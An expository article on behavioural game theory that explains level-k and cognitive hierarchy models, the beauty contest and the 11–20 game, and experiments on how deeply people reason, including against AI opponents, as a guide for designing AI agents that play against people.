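# How many levels of strategic reasoning about people an AI should use

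## Levels of strategic reasoning and the games that reveal them

Strategic reasoning is the thinking needed for a decision whose outcome also depends on what other people decide. Drivers meeting at a narrow bridge and bidders at an auction both use it, because each has to predict someone who is trying to predict them. These predictions can in principle nest without end, but people stop after some number of steps, and that number is their depth of strategic reasoning. Behavioural game theory, the branch of economics that studies how people really play games, measures this depth. It has become a design question for artificial intelligence because software that bids, drives or negotiates among people also has to predict them, and it doesn't have to stop at the same depth they do.

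### The beauty contest

In a game economists call the beauty contest, each player secretly writes down a number from 0 to 100. The player whose number is closest to two thirds of the average of all the numbers wins a fixed prize, and players who tie share it. Economists write p for the fraction, which is two thirds here and which all the players know. The name goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers picked the prettiest faces from a set of photographs and won by matching the average taste of all entrants.

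A player who gives the others no thought might write any number from 0 to 100. Numbers picked blindly from that range average 50, so a player who expects blind picking should write two thirds of 50, or 33.3. A player who expects everyone else to write 33.3 should write 22.2, and repeating the reasoning gives 14.8, then 9.9, then 6.6. By the tenth step the number is below 1, and further steps bring it closer to 0 without reaching it.

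A level-0 player does not reason about others at all. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, assumes that this player chooses 50, either because it is the average of random picks or because it stands out. A best reply is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the others will do. A level-k player believes that everyone else is level k−1 and plays the best reply to that. A level-1 player therefore writes 33.3, a level-2 player writes 22.2, and a level-k player writes 50 × p^k. Depth is k, the number of best replies a player has worked out starting from level-0. Keynes's own contest amounts to p = 1, and Nagel points out that it cannot separate the levels, because every level then chooses 50.

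People who reason at a low level may be able to reason at a higher one. Every player above level-0 chooses the best response to some belief about the others, so a player who could compute twenty steps will still guess 33.3 if she expects the others to pick at random. In their survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) suspect that people stop early mainly because they expect others to, though they grant that the evidence is not conclusive.

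A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player's is a best reply to the others'. The only one in this contest is for everybody to write 0, the number at the bottom of the ladder. If any players wrote positive numbers, two thirds of the average would be below the highest number, so whoever wrote that number would have done better with a lower one. Finding an equilibrium requires making everyone's beliefs and choices consistent with each other at once, whereas level-k reasoning needs only a finite number of best-reply calculations. *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior* (2018) draws this contrast. A level-k player can stop after any of these calculations, and most people stop after one or two.

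The arithmetic above simplifies in two ways. First, a player's own number counts towards the average, so with fifteen players the level-1 number that hits the target exactly is 32.6, not 33.3. Second, the best reply is not unique. If the other fourteen players all wrote 50, 33 would win, but so would 20, since both are closer to the target than 50 is. Researchers therefore take the target itself as the player's "best guess", as *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2025) does. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so everyone from level-1 upwards should write 0 and the game cannot separate their levels.

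### Mixed beliefs and noisy choices

A level-2 player assumes that everyone else is level-1 and makes no allowance for anyone who chose a number at random. *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) relaxes this assumption. In its cognitive hierarchy model, a player who takes k steps of reasoning expects a mixture of players at all the lower steps, from 0 to k−1, and gets their relative proportions right. She still overlooks anyone who reasons as far as she does or further, which Camerer and colleagues defend by citing overconfidence and the limits of working memory.

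The proportions follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts. It has one adjustable number, written τ (tau), which is the average number of steps in the population:

f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

Here f(k) is the share of players who take exactly k steps. The ratio of f(k) to f(k−1) is τ/k, so each further step becomes rarer relative to the one before, which is what one would expect if each step is harder than the last. A player at step k cuts this distribution off below her own step and rescales what remains so that it adds up to 1:

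g_k(h) = f(h) / [f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1)], for h = 0, 1, …, k−1

She then plays the best reply to a crowd with those shares. Kader and Lee use the example of τ = 1.5, where a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. In the beauty contest, that crowd's average guess is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, so she guesses two thirds of 40, or 26.7. Players at higher steps reason the same way.

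| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-k | 50 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, τ = 1.5 | 50 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 23.9 | 22.8 |

The lower row, for the cognitive hierarchy model, levels off at about 22.3 because each further step adds so few players, whereas the level-k model continues towards 0. This is the main practical difference between the models. As k grows, a cognitive hierarchy player's beliefs about the other players become more accurate, while a level-k player's become less accurate because it assumes everyone else reasons at a level that few people reach.

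Up to this point everyone above level-0 has computed perfectly from whatever they believe. Real people slip, and they slip more readily when a slip costs them little. Quantal response is the name for a noisy best reply, in which a player chooses better actions more often, but not always. The usual version is logistic:

P(a) = exp(λ · u(a)) / Σ exp(λ · u(a′))

P(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, u(a) is the action's expected payoff, and the sum runs over all available actions. λ (lambda) is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player ignores payoffs and picks at random; as λ grows, the noisy reply approaches the exact one. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, plot the formula for two actions at λ = 0.2 and λ = 2. If one action is worth 5 units more than the other, the formula gives it a 73% chance at λ = 0.2 and almost 100%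 at λ = 2. A λ fitted to payoffs in cents is wrong for the same payoffs in dollars, so Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, converted the payoffs of ten studies into expected cents before making any comparisons.

Noise and limited depth are separate departures from perfect rationality. In a quantal response equilibrium, players reply noisily to one another's noisy choices, but their beliefs about those choices are correct. Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models instead keep exact best replies and drop the requirement that beliefs match behaviour, as Evans and Prokopenko (2021) observe in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*. The quantal cognitive hierarchy model that Wright and Leyton-Brown use drops both requirements. Each player replies noisily to the mixture of lower levels, and a third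 parameter, ε, adds level-0 players beyond the Poisson share.

The combination can make depth hard to measure. If a player reasons five steps but has a λ near 0, their choices are almost random and look the same as those of a level-0 player who picks at random.

### The 11–20 game

In the beauty contest, players can reach the same number by different reasoning. Some rule out numbers instead of moving up level by level. Two thirds of the average can never exceed 66.7, so nobody should write more than that, and if nobody does, nobody should write more than 44.4, and so on. Others go straight to the equilibrium. As the table shows, a modest change in what a player believes about the other players also moves her best guess by several points. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game to avoid these problems.

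Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, without knowing what the other requests. Each receives the amount requested. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

Someone who does not want to think about the other player will ask for 20, which is the largest amount and is guaranteed. The best reply to 20 is 19, which brings in 39 shekels. The best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11. A player's level is 20 minus the request, so 11 is level-9. Nobody may ask for 10, so the best reply to 11 is to give up the bonus and ask for 20, which makes level-10 look the same as level-0.

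Requests in this game reveal a player's level of reasoning more clearly than guesses in the beauty contest, for several reasons. The rules come close to stating the best reply, so players have little room for error in working it out. Undercutting takes nothing away from the other player, so a kind player has no reason to avoid it. No request is plainly bad, and no single request is an equilibrium that a clever player might choose directly. There is a Nash equilibrium, but it consists of probabilities: request 20 with a chance of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. Each of these requests then earns 20 shekels on average (17, for example, brings 17 plus a 15% chance of 20 more). Hardly anyone would arrive at these probabilities by intuition.

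A level-2 player can ask for 18 without being certain that the other player is level-1. Suppose she thinks the other will probably ask for 19 but might ask for 20. If q is the probability of 19, a request for 18 has an expected value of 18 + 20q, and a request for 19 has an expected value of 19 + 20(1 − q). Asking for 18 is better when q exceeds 52.5%, and that choice still marks her as level-2.

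Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, argue that a game can reveal a player's level only if each level, up to the deepest one being measured, leads to a different action. Their counterexample is a negotiation in which two sides claim items from a common pool and both get nothing if the claims overlap. The best reply to any claim is to take whatever it leaves. Level-0 claims some bundle, level-1 claims the rest, and level-2 claims the original bundle again, so it cannot be distinguished from level-0. The beauty contest meets the condition in theory, but players mostly write whole numbers, and after rounding, level-9 and level-10 both write 1.

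### What level-0 does to the levels above it

All these calculations depend on what level-0 does, which the modeller has to assume. In the beauty contest, every level's guess is proportional to the level-0 guess. If level-0 guesses 100 instead of 50, the next three levels guess 66.7, 44.4 and 29.6, each double its earlier value. If level-0 guesses 33.3, level-1 guesses 22.2, which was the level-2 guess when level-0 guessed 50. A guess of 22 therefore doesn't identify a player's level without an assumption about level-0.

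The 11–20 game reduces the problem. The best reply to 20 is 19, and 19 is also the best reply if level-0 picks all ten requests with equal chance, because any request below 20 then has a one-in-ten chance of the bonus and 19 is the largest of them. Arad and Rubinstein count this among the game's main advantages. The game doesn't remove the problem completely, because a player who expected an unthinking opponent to request 15 would request 14, and an observer who subtracted from 20 would mistake one step of reasoning for six.

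In other games, the assumption about level-0 can matter more than the depth of reasoning. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare without consulting. If both hunt stag, each gets 10. A hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing, and a hare is worth 6 whatever the other does. If level-0 chooses at random, hunting stag is worth 5 on average to level-1, so level-1 hunts hare. Level-2's best reply is also to hunt hare, and the same holds for every higher level. If level-0 instead chooses the action with the best possible outcome, it hunts stag, and so does every higher level. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. In this game, a player who is wrong about level-0 chooses wrongly at every depth.

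Level-0 players may hardly exist. Crawford and colleagues describe level-0 as mainly a level-1 player's model of other people, so it can influence play even if nobody behaves that way. Most researchers assume that level-0 players choose uniformly at random, except where the setting suggests something better. If players can send messages before they act, level-0 players are assumed to tell the truth and believe what they hear. If some options have eye-catching labels, they are assumed to favor those. In auctions, some researchers assume that a level-0 bidder offers what the item is worth to him, while others assume that he bids at random. *Going... going... wrong* (2021) tests these two assumptions side by side.

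Choosing at random requires no insight into the game, but Wright and Leyton-Brown object that it is often an implausible model of level-0 players, for instance when one action pays everybody badly whatever happens. Even a thoughtless player would have little reason to choose that action as often as the others, and nobody would have much reason to expect it. They propose that level-0 players follow simple rules that anyone can work out from the payoffs, such as choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad or the one whose best outcome is highest. They allow only rules that involve no beliefs about other people pursuing their own payoffs, since such beliefs would already be strategic reasoning. Level-0 players can therefore be fairly sophisticated, but unlike level-1 players, they don't model the other side's aims.

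### A depth that somebody has to choose

Researchers can observe how many levels deep a person reasons, but designers can at least partly set an AI's depth. A few lines of code compute the fiftieth level of the beauty contest as easily as the second. Language models have different limits from people. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) attributes the models' limits to computing budget, the length of text they can handle and the make-up of their training data, and people's to working memory, time pressure and attention. Zhang and Sarkar tested language models against opponents as deep as level-9, where correct play takes ten steps. Designers can also ask for shallower reasoning. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) instructed AI agents to reason strategically to different degrees and had them play the 11–20 game.

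How many steps of reasoning an AI should take depends on how many steps the people it faces take and where they start. If the other players write 33 and 22, a player who reasons all the way to 0 loses to those who wrote 22, and so does a player who stays at 50. Somebody therefore has to decide how many steps the AI will take, even when it is able to take more.

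## How many steps people take, and how the opponent changes that

Most people playing these games for the first time take one or two steps of reasoning, and few take more than three. In most of the experiments behind that finding, people played against other people. The experiments are weaker evidence of how far people could reason if they had reason to, or of how they play when they know their opponent is a machine.

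### First guesses in the beauty contest

Nagel ran the beauty contest in ten sessions of 15 to 18 people. Players wrote a number on a card, and the winner of each round took 20 German marks, then about $13. The fraction p was 1/2 for 48 players and 2/3 for another 67. (The remaining sessions used 4/3, which pushes guesses up towards 100.)

The average first guess was 27.05 at p = 1/2 and 36.73 at p = 2/3. Nobody wrote 0 in either set of sessions, and only 6% wrote a number below 10. The best guesses given what the others wrote would have been about 13.5 and 25, both close to the level-2 numbers.

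An average of 36.73 could come from a crowd that all guessed about 37 or from a mix of deep reasoners and people guessing at random. Nagel therefore drew a band around each level's number and counted the guesses inside it. At p = 2/3, the bands are 45 to 50 for level-0, 30 to 37 for level-1, 20 to 25 for level-2 and 13 to 16 for level-3. *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels* (Agranov, Potamites and colleagues, 2012) reports that 7.5% of Nagel's players fell in the level-0 band, 26% in level-1, 24% in level-2 and 2% in level-3. More guesses fell in the bands than would by chance, but about four in ten fell outside all of them.

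The same groups played four rounds and saw the results after each. Guesses fell quickly. In one session at p = 2/3, the median (the middle guess) went from 35 to 17, 9 and then 3. Guesses fell mainly because the players updated their starting point, and Nagel found little sign that they were learning to reason more deeply. When she used the previous round's average as the starting point instead of 50, two steps remained the most common depth in every round.

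### One number for a whole population

The simplest way to estimate τ, the average number of steps in the cognitive hierarchy model, is to find the value at which the model's average guess equals the observed one. At τ = 1.1 and p = 2/3, the model puts 33% of players at step 0, 37% at step 1, 20% at step 2, 7% at step 3 and a few at higher steps. Players at steps 0 to 3 guess 50, 33.3, 27.5 and 25.5. The weighted average of all guesses is 36.9, very near the 36.73 that Nagel observed. At p = 1/2, matching the observed average of 27.05 takes a τ of about 1.5.

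Camerer, Ho and Chong found that an average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games. Their estimates for the beauty contest ranged from about 1 for a group of chief executives to 3.7 for game theorists. Matching averages is a crude method, though, because a few people who write 90 or 100 will lower the estimate for the whole group.

*Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that also find differences between people. People who score higher on a cognitive ability test choose lower numbers. Teams of three or four do better than individuals, while teams of two play much like one person. In a version of the game for children, equilibrium play rises from 18% at age five to 61% at age ten and then levels off.

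### Sixteen games for each player

We can learn little about a person from one guess. In *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) had each person play 16 different games without learning the results. In each game, each player has her own range of permitted guesses and her own multiplier, and earns more the closer her guess is to her multiplier times the other player's guess.

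Suppose Ann may guess from 100 to 500 and aims for 0.7 times Bob's guess, while Bob may guess from 300 to 900 and aims for 1.3 times Ann's. If Bob picks at random, he averages 600, so a level-1 Ann guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420. A level-1 Bob expects Ann to average 300 and guesses 390, so a level-2 Ann guesses 273. A level-2 Bob expects Ann to guess 420 and guesses 546, so a level-3 Ann guesses 382. In equilibrium, Bob guesses his lower limit of 300 and Ann guesses 210. Ann's four possible guesses are far apart, and their order changes from game to game. If she follows one rule through 16 games, her guesses therefore form a pattern that is unlikely to arise by chance.

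Costa-Gomes and Crawford classified 43 of their 88 players as level-1, 20 as level-2 and 3 as level-3. Another 14 came closest to equilibrium play. Costa-Gomes and Crawford also recorded which ranges and multipliers each player looked up, since a player who never looks at their opponent's multiplier can't be working out the opponent's best reply.

### What people request in the 11–20 game

Arad and Rubinstein designed the 11–20 game partly to test whether people would reason more deeply without the usual obstacles. Their players were economics undergraduates at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. In the basic game, 74% of them requested 17, 18 or 19, compared with 45% in equilibrium.

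| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Equilibrium of the basic game, % | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Basic game, 108 players, % | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Cycle version, 72 players, % | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Costless version, 53 players, % | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |

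After choosing, the students wrote down their reasons. Almost everyone who requested 18 or 19, and 77% of those who requested 17, described working down from 20. Those who requested 11 to 16 often described guessing. Only one person explained a request of 16 as four steps of reasoning, and nobody explained a lower request as five or more.

The two other versions of the game test why people stop. In the basic game, each further step gives up one more guaranteed shekel, so level-4 may have seemed too expensive. The costless version removes that reason by guaranteeing 20 shekels to a player who chooses 20 and 17 to a player who chooses anything else, with the usual bonus for choosing one below the other player. People still didn't take more steps. In the cycle version, a request of 20 also wins the bonus if the other player requests 11, which makes 20 a little more attractive. The share requesting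 20 rose from 6% in the basic game to 13%, and the share requesting 19 rose from 12% to 47%. Students apparently expected more of their classmates to request 20, so more of them chose 19.

### From choices to a distribution of levels

The table gives the percentage of players who requested 17, but some of them may have picked the number for no strategic reason. To separate the levels from this noise, Arad and Rubinstein used maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable.

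Suppose each player either belongs to one of the levels 0 to 3 and makes that level's request, or picks one of the ten requests at random. If ε is the share who pick at random and π(k) is the share of level k among the rest, the probability of a request r is

P(r) = (1 − ε) · π(20 − r) + ε/10

with π equal to zero above level-3. The probability of the whole data set is the product of these probabilities over all 108 players. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

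ln L = Σ n(r) · ln P(r)

Here n(r) is the number of players who requested r. The best values of ε and π maximize this sum. Simple arithmetic gives these values in this model, while complicated models require a computer search.

In this model, only random players request 11 to 16, and 21 of the 108 students did so, or 19.4%. Random players make those six requests 60% of the time, so their share ε is 19.4% ÷ 0.6, or 32%. Each of the other four requests should then include random players equal to 3.2% of all players. Subtracting this from the 32.4% who asked for 17 leaves 29.2%, and dividing by the 68% of players who are not random gives a level-3 share of 43%. The same steps give 39% for level-2, 13% for level-1 and 5% for level-0, matching the estimates Arad and Rubinstein report.

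The model must include random players because without them, a single request of 13 would give the whole data set probability zero. Equilibrium play fails for the same reason, since it never produces a request below 15.

Adding a level-4 type can only improve the fit, so the improvement has to be tested for significance. With level 4 included, an estimated 5% of the non-random players are level-4, and ε falls to 26%. The log-likelihood rises by about 1.7, which the standard test doubles to about 3.5. This is below 3.84, the value that chance alone would exceed one time in twenty if there were no level-4 players, so the improvement is not significant. Arad and Rubinstein likewise could not reject the hypothesis that levels 4 and 5 were absent. The result is close enough to the threshold that there could still be a few real level-4 players, although the students' written reasons make that unlikely.

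The estimated number of steps also depends on the model. Fitting the cognitive hierarchy model to the same requests gives an average of 2.36 steps (τ). In that model, everyone who takes three or more steps requests 17, because deeper players still expect many opponents to take fewer steps. A request of 17 therefore can't be used to tell whether a player took three steps or six.

### Why an observed depth can understate ability

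A player who requests 18 may be able to take five steps but see no point in doing so. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that their students stopped where they did because they did not believe others would take more than two steps. Agranov and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by changing the opponents but not the game.

Agranov and colleagues had students play the beauty contest at p = 2/3 in groups of eight for a $10 prize. At New York University, 91 students played against fellow students. Another 99 played against seven economics graduate students who, according to the instructions, had training in such games. A further 85 played against seven computers and knew that each would draw a random number from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the guesses into Nagel's bands.

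| Opponents | Mean guess | Level-0 | Level-1 | Level-2 | Level-3 | Near 0 | In no band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow students | 35.1 | 8% | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% | 41% |
| Graduate students | 28.6 | 10% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| Random computers | 34.3 | 9% | 49% | – | – | – | 42% |

About half the students in each group (51%, 55% and 49%) reached level 1 or deeper, but the groups differed in how far that half went. Computers that guess at random are level-0 players, so the best reply to them is the level-1 guess, however able the student is. That guess is 31.8 when the student's own number counts towards the average. Students who would have written 22 or 15 against their classmates had good reason to write about 32 against the computers, and they would look like level-1 thinkers to anyone who didn't know who their opponents were. Against graduate students, a tenth guessed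 almost 0, which nobody did against classmates.

The mean guess was nearly the same against fellow students and random computers, although the mix of reasoning levels that produced it was very different.

These comparisons are between different students. In a fourth group, 54 students at the University of British Columbia each made eight guesses against sets of opponents that ranged from seven computers to seven graduate students. Their average guess fell as graduate students replaced computers, although a little more than half of the 54 seemed to guess at random throughout.

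The effect is large enough to matter for prediction. A designer who fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to the New York averages without knowing about the opponents would estimate τ at about 1.3 for the students facing classmates and about 2.2 for those facing graduate students. Both groups were first-year students at the same university, and Agranov and colleagues saw no reason to think that their classes differed in ability.

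Ability still limits some people's reasoning. In the computer group, the instructions told students exactly how their opponents would play, yet around half did not give the level-1 reply. In the two-player beauty contest, 0 is never worse than any other number, so expectations about the opponent can't explain why someone would choose a different one. Alekseenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Grosskopf and Nagel in which only 10% of students and 37% of people attending academic conferences on decision-making chose 0.

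So an observed depth is a lower bound on a player's ability only if she reasoned her way to the choice. For example, a student who asks for 13 because it is her lucky number looks like a level-7 reasoner.

### When it pays to stop thinking

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, put ability, stakes and beliefs about the opponent into a single model. Each further step of reasoning has a cost c(k), which depends on the person and on how hard the game is to think about. It also has a value v(k), which depends on what is at stake. The person goes on as long as the next step is worth its cost and stops at the first k for which

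c(k + 1) > v(k + 1)

This k is her cognitive bound. She looks only one step ahead, since she can't know what she would discover after several more. Alaoui and Penta claim only that people behave as if they made this calculation, not that anyone makes it consciously.

Each step of reasoning need not take more effort than the last. In the 11–20 game, a player who has worked out 19, 18 and 17 may notice the pattern and then continue down to 11 with almost no further effort. A slightly higher stake could therefore move her from three steps to all nine.

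Her bound limits what she can play, but what she does play also depends on where she thinks the other player stops. In the simplest case, where she assumes that both sides agree about who is the better reasoner, the rule is

level played = the smaller of (own bound) and (opponent's supposed bound + 1)

A player with a bound of 4 who thinks her opponent stops after one step plays level-2 and requests 18. If she thinks he would take six steps, she plays level-4 and requests 16, because she has not followed the reasoning any further. The same person's observed level can therefore change by two without any change in her ability.

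This differs from Agranov and colleagues' account of their results. They suppose that a level-2 student who faces graduate students assumes they are at level-3 and replies at level-4, above her starting level. Alaoui and Penta would say that she already had a bound of at least 4 but didn't need to reason that far against her classmates. We can't tell from the guesses alone which account is right, but under either one, her play against classmates is a poor measure of what she can do.

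Alaoui and Penta tested their model with a modified 11–20 game in which players who make the same request each get 10 extra tokens. The best reply to 11 is now 11, so a level-10 player no longer makes the same request as a level-0 player. They divided players into two groups, by degree subject in one experiment and by test score in another, and told them which group their opponent came from. They also varied the bonus for undercutting by exactly one. Raising it from 20 to 80, for example, makes another step of reasoning more valuable without changing how hard the game is to think through.

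People reasoned at deeper levels when the bonus was larger and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated. Their beliefs about opponents mattered more when the incentive to think was weaker. Designers of an AI that will bid or negotiate for large sums therefore have reason not to rely on a pilot study with small prizes, which may underestimate how deeply people will reason when more money is at stake.

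### People who know they are playing against AI

If people adjust to graduate students and random computers, they presumably adjust to AI too, in a direction that depends on what they think of it. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) ran a laboratory experiment on this with 72 university students in April 2024. The students played a three-player beauty contest at p = 2/3 for a prize of £3, first against two other students and later against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The students learned no results until the end.

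Students guessed 29 on average against people and 23 against the language models. A difference that large would arise by chance about four times in a thousand. Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average. Another 38% guessed higher, by 7.3 points on average, and the rest guessed the same against both.

Much of the movement came from students who went all the way to 0. Their share rose from 4.2% against people to 15.3% against the models, or from 3 students to 11. Without the zeros, the two averages are 30.5 and 27.2. When Barak and Costa-Gomes dropped everyone who had chosen 0 in either contest, the remaining difference was only marginally significant. (They count 20 such students, although 3 and 11 add up to 14 at most.)

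The order of play is a more serious problem. Every student played several contests against people before playing the models, and guesses tend to fall with practice even without feedback. In three of the four sessions, the matching contest against people came late in the sequence, so students had already had most of this practice by then. In those sessions the gap shrinks to 4.1 points, and chance alone would produce one that large about 15% of the time. The rise in zeros, from 5.6% to 16.7%, holds up somewhat better.

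Barak and Costa-Gomes attribute the shift mainly to strong reasoners. A student counted as a strong reasoner if she chose 0 in at least one two-player contest, found the winning number when shown the guesses of eight opponents, and made a choice that fitted her own predictions about other students. About 36% of strong reasoners chose 0 against the models, compared with 10% of the others. The evidence for this difference is weak, and the figures are not quite consistent, because the test compares groups of 17 and 55 although only 12 students met all three conditions.

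Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. This expectation is odd because the prize was fixed at £3, so sharing would only divide it. The instructions may have encouraged high expectations by describing the opponents as "advanced generative artificial intelligence chatbots".

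Both models had guessed 50, the level-0 number. The students had overestimated the models' reasoning, but this didn't reduce their earnings. If a student expects two perfect reasoners and writes 0, while both models write 50, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2. Her guess is 22.2 away from the target and the models' guesses are 27.8 away, so she wins. Every other whole number below 50 wins too, so a student who correctly predicted two guesses of 50 would have earned the same amount.

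This is a feature of the three-player game. If both opponents write the same positive number g, a guess of 0 makes the target 4g/9, which is always closer to 0 than to g. A guess of 0 can lose when the opponents' numbers differ. If they write 20 and 50, the target is 15.6 and 20 wins. A guess of 0 can also lose in larger groups. Against seven opponents who all write 50, the target is 29.2, which is closer to 50. An experiment to measure how much people lose by overrating an AI would therefore need at least five players if the AI opponents all guess alike, or a different game, such as the 11–20 game.

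Data on how people play against each other can mislead the designer of an AI that will play against people. Suppose an AI plays a three-player contest against two people, and its designer has data only from contests among people, who chose 29 on average. Because the AI's own number counts toward the average, its best guess is four sevenths of the other two players' average, or 16.6. If the two people know about the AI and lower their average to 23, as the students did, the best guess is 13.1. Some people would have dropped to 0 and others would not have changed their number, so the change in the average alone would not describe them well.

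A designer also can't assume that people reason more deeply against machines. Capable students took one step against the random computers in the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, while some students chose 0 against the chatbots. People were responding to what they believed about the particular machine, and those beliefs may change as machines do. Alekseenko and colleagues found that models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, played the beauty contest with more sophistication than the people in the original experiments. Students were wrong to expect deep reasoning from ChatGPT 3.5, but they would be less wrong to expect it from these later models. Barak and Costa-Gomes leave open how people's beliefs develop with newer models or after repeated play with feedback. Until someone measures that, the safest data for a designer come from people who face the actual AI, at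 realistic stakes, and who know as much about it as its future users will.

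## Predicting people in a game that nobody has tested

Designers rarely have data on people playing the exact game their AI will face, so they have to extrapolate from other games. They might carry over one person's level of reasoning, or the spread of levels in a population. The evidence that one person's level carries over is poor.

### Does a person's level carry over?

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested whether someone who reasons at level 2 in one game also does so in another. They had 116 students at Ohio State University play six two-person guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed, and four undercutting games. In the simplest undercutting game, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number, or by picking exactly one less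 than the other's number when that number is 4 or less. A level-1 player picks 4, the best reply to an opponent who picks at random. Level-2 players pick 3, level-3 players pick 2, and players at higher levels pick 1.

Students' levels in the undercutting games had no correlation with their levels in the guessing games. Rankings didn't carry over either. Knowing that Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in the undercutting games didn't help predict which of them would reason more deeply in the guessing games. Levels were moderately stable from game to game within the undercutting family, but not stable at all within the guessing family.

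Georganas and colleagues also gave each student five short tests, including IQ questions, a memory test with strings of digits and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The scores mostly did not predict students' levels. Each student then played every game against a random fellow student, against the best scorer on the tests and against the worst. Some students changed their play against the best scorer, but neither their own scores nor their levels predicted which students would.

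One explanation is that level-k reasoning is only one of several ways people approach a game, and that some games prompt it more than others. The undercutting games set out every payoff in a table. By contrast, when Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs in a guessing game so that some guesses were best whatever the opponent did, students hardly changed their guesses, and very few chose one of the best ones. Many of them were probably not working out best replies. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had found clearer levels in such games, but only after longer instructions and a test on best replies, which most people who bid against an AI will not have had.

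People's levels may be more stable across very similar games. Georganas and colleagues report Camerer's calculation that, across 22 matrix games, people's average level in the first half accounted for 37% of the variation in their level in the second half. For whole populations, Camerer, Ho and Chong found that using one value of τ for all their games reduced accuracy relatively little. But the spread of levels among the Ohio students still shifted considerably from one guessing game to the next.

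### Thousands of games with two choices each

Researchers need many more games to find out what does carry over. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 2,416, which is 17 times as many as in the largest earlier collection. They counted each of 1,208 payoff tables twice, once from each player's side. In every game, two players choose between two actions, and payoffs run from 1 to 50 points. Of the 4,900 Americans recruited online, 4,673 finished. Each played 20 games, with a new opponent each time, and saw no results until the end. They made 93,460 decisions in total, about 39 per game.

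This is one of the games. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is your opponent's.

| | Opponent picks C | Opponent picks D |
|---|---|---|
| You pick A | 17, 20 | 30, 7 |
| You pick B | 34, 2 | 15, 2 |

If you are level-1, you expect C and D equally often, so you pick B, which is worth 24.5 on average, over A, which is worth 23.5. If you are level-2, you expect a level-1 opponent, who picks C because it is worth 11 to him on average and D is worth only 4.5. You also pick B, because against C it is worth 34 and A is worth 17. B is therefore better by 1 point for level-1 and by 17 points for level-2. If choices are noisy, level-1 players will pick A almost as often as B, while level-2 players will seldom pick it. The share of people who pick A therefore helps you tell the levels apart, even though B is the best action for both.

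Zhu and colleagues fitted models that combine a level with quantal response and risk aversion, a preference for safer payoffs over gambles with the same average. Some of the models also have a separate setting for how noisy a player thinks her opponent is. If a level-2 player in the game above thinks her opponent will pick C only 80% of the time, B's advantage falls from 17 points to 10.6. If she thinks he picks at random, it falls to 1 point, the same as for a level-1 player. This setting can therefore place a player anywhere between level-1 and level-2.

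The yardstick for all these models was a neural network that took the eight payoffs as input and predicted the share of people choosing each action, with no game theory built in. The score, called completeness, measures how far a model gets from random guessing towards the network's accuracy on games left out of the fitting:

completeness = (error of random guessing − error of model) / (error of random guessing − error of network)

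The average squared error is 0.0875 for random guessing, 0.0218 for level-1 with noise and risk aversion, and 0.0073 for the network. The level-1 model reduces the error of random guessing by 0.0657 and the network reduces it by 0.0802, so the model's completeness is 0.0657 ÷ 0.0802, or 82%. Zhu and colleagues also calculate completeness with R², the share of variation between games that a model accounts for, and average the two results. A model that scores 100% predicts only as well as the network, whose own R² is 0.92.

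Nash equilibrium scores 22% in the published article and 24% in the 2024 preprint. The preprint's figure overstates how well Nash equilibrium predicts, because it uses R² alone. By squared error, Nash equilibrium does worse than random guessing (0.1625 against 0.0875), since it often predicts that everyone will pick the same action.

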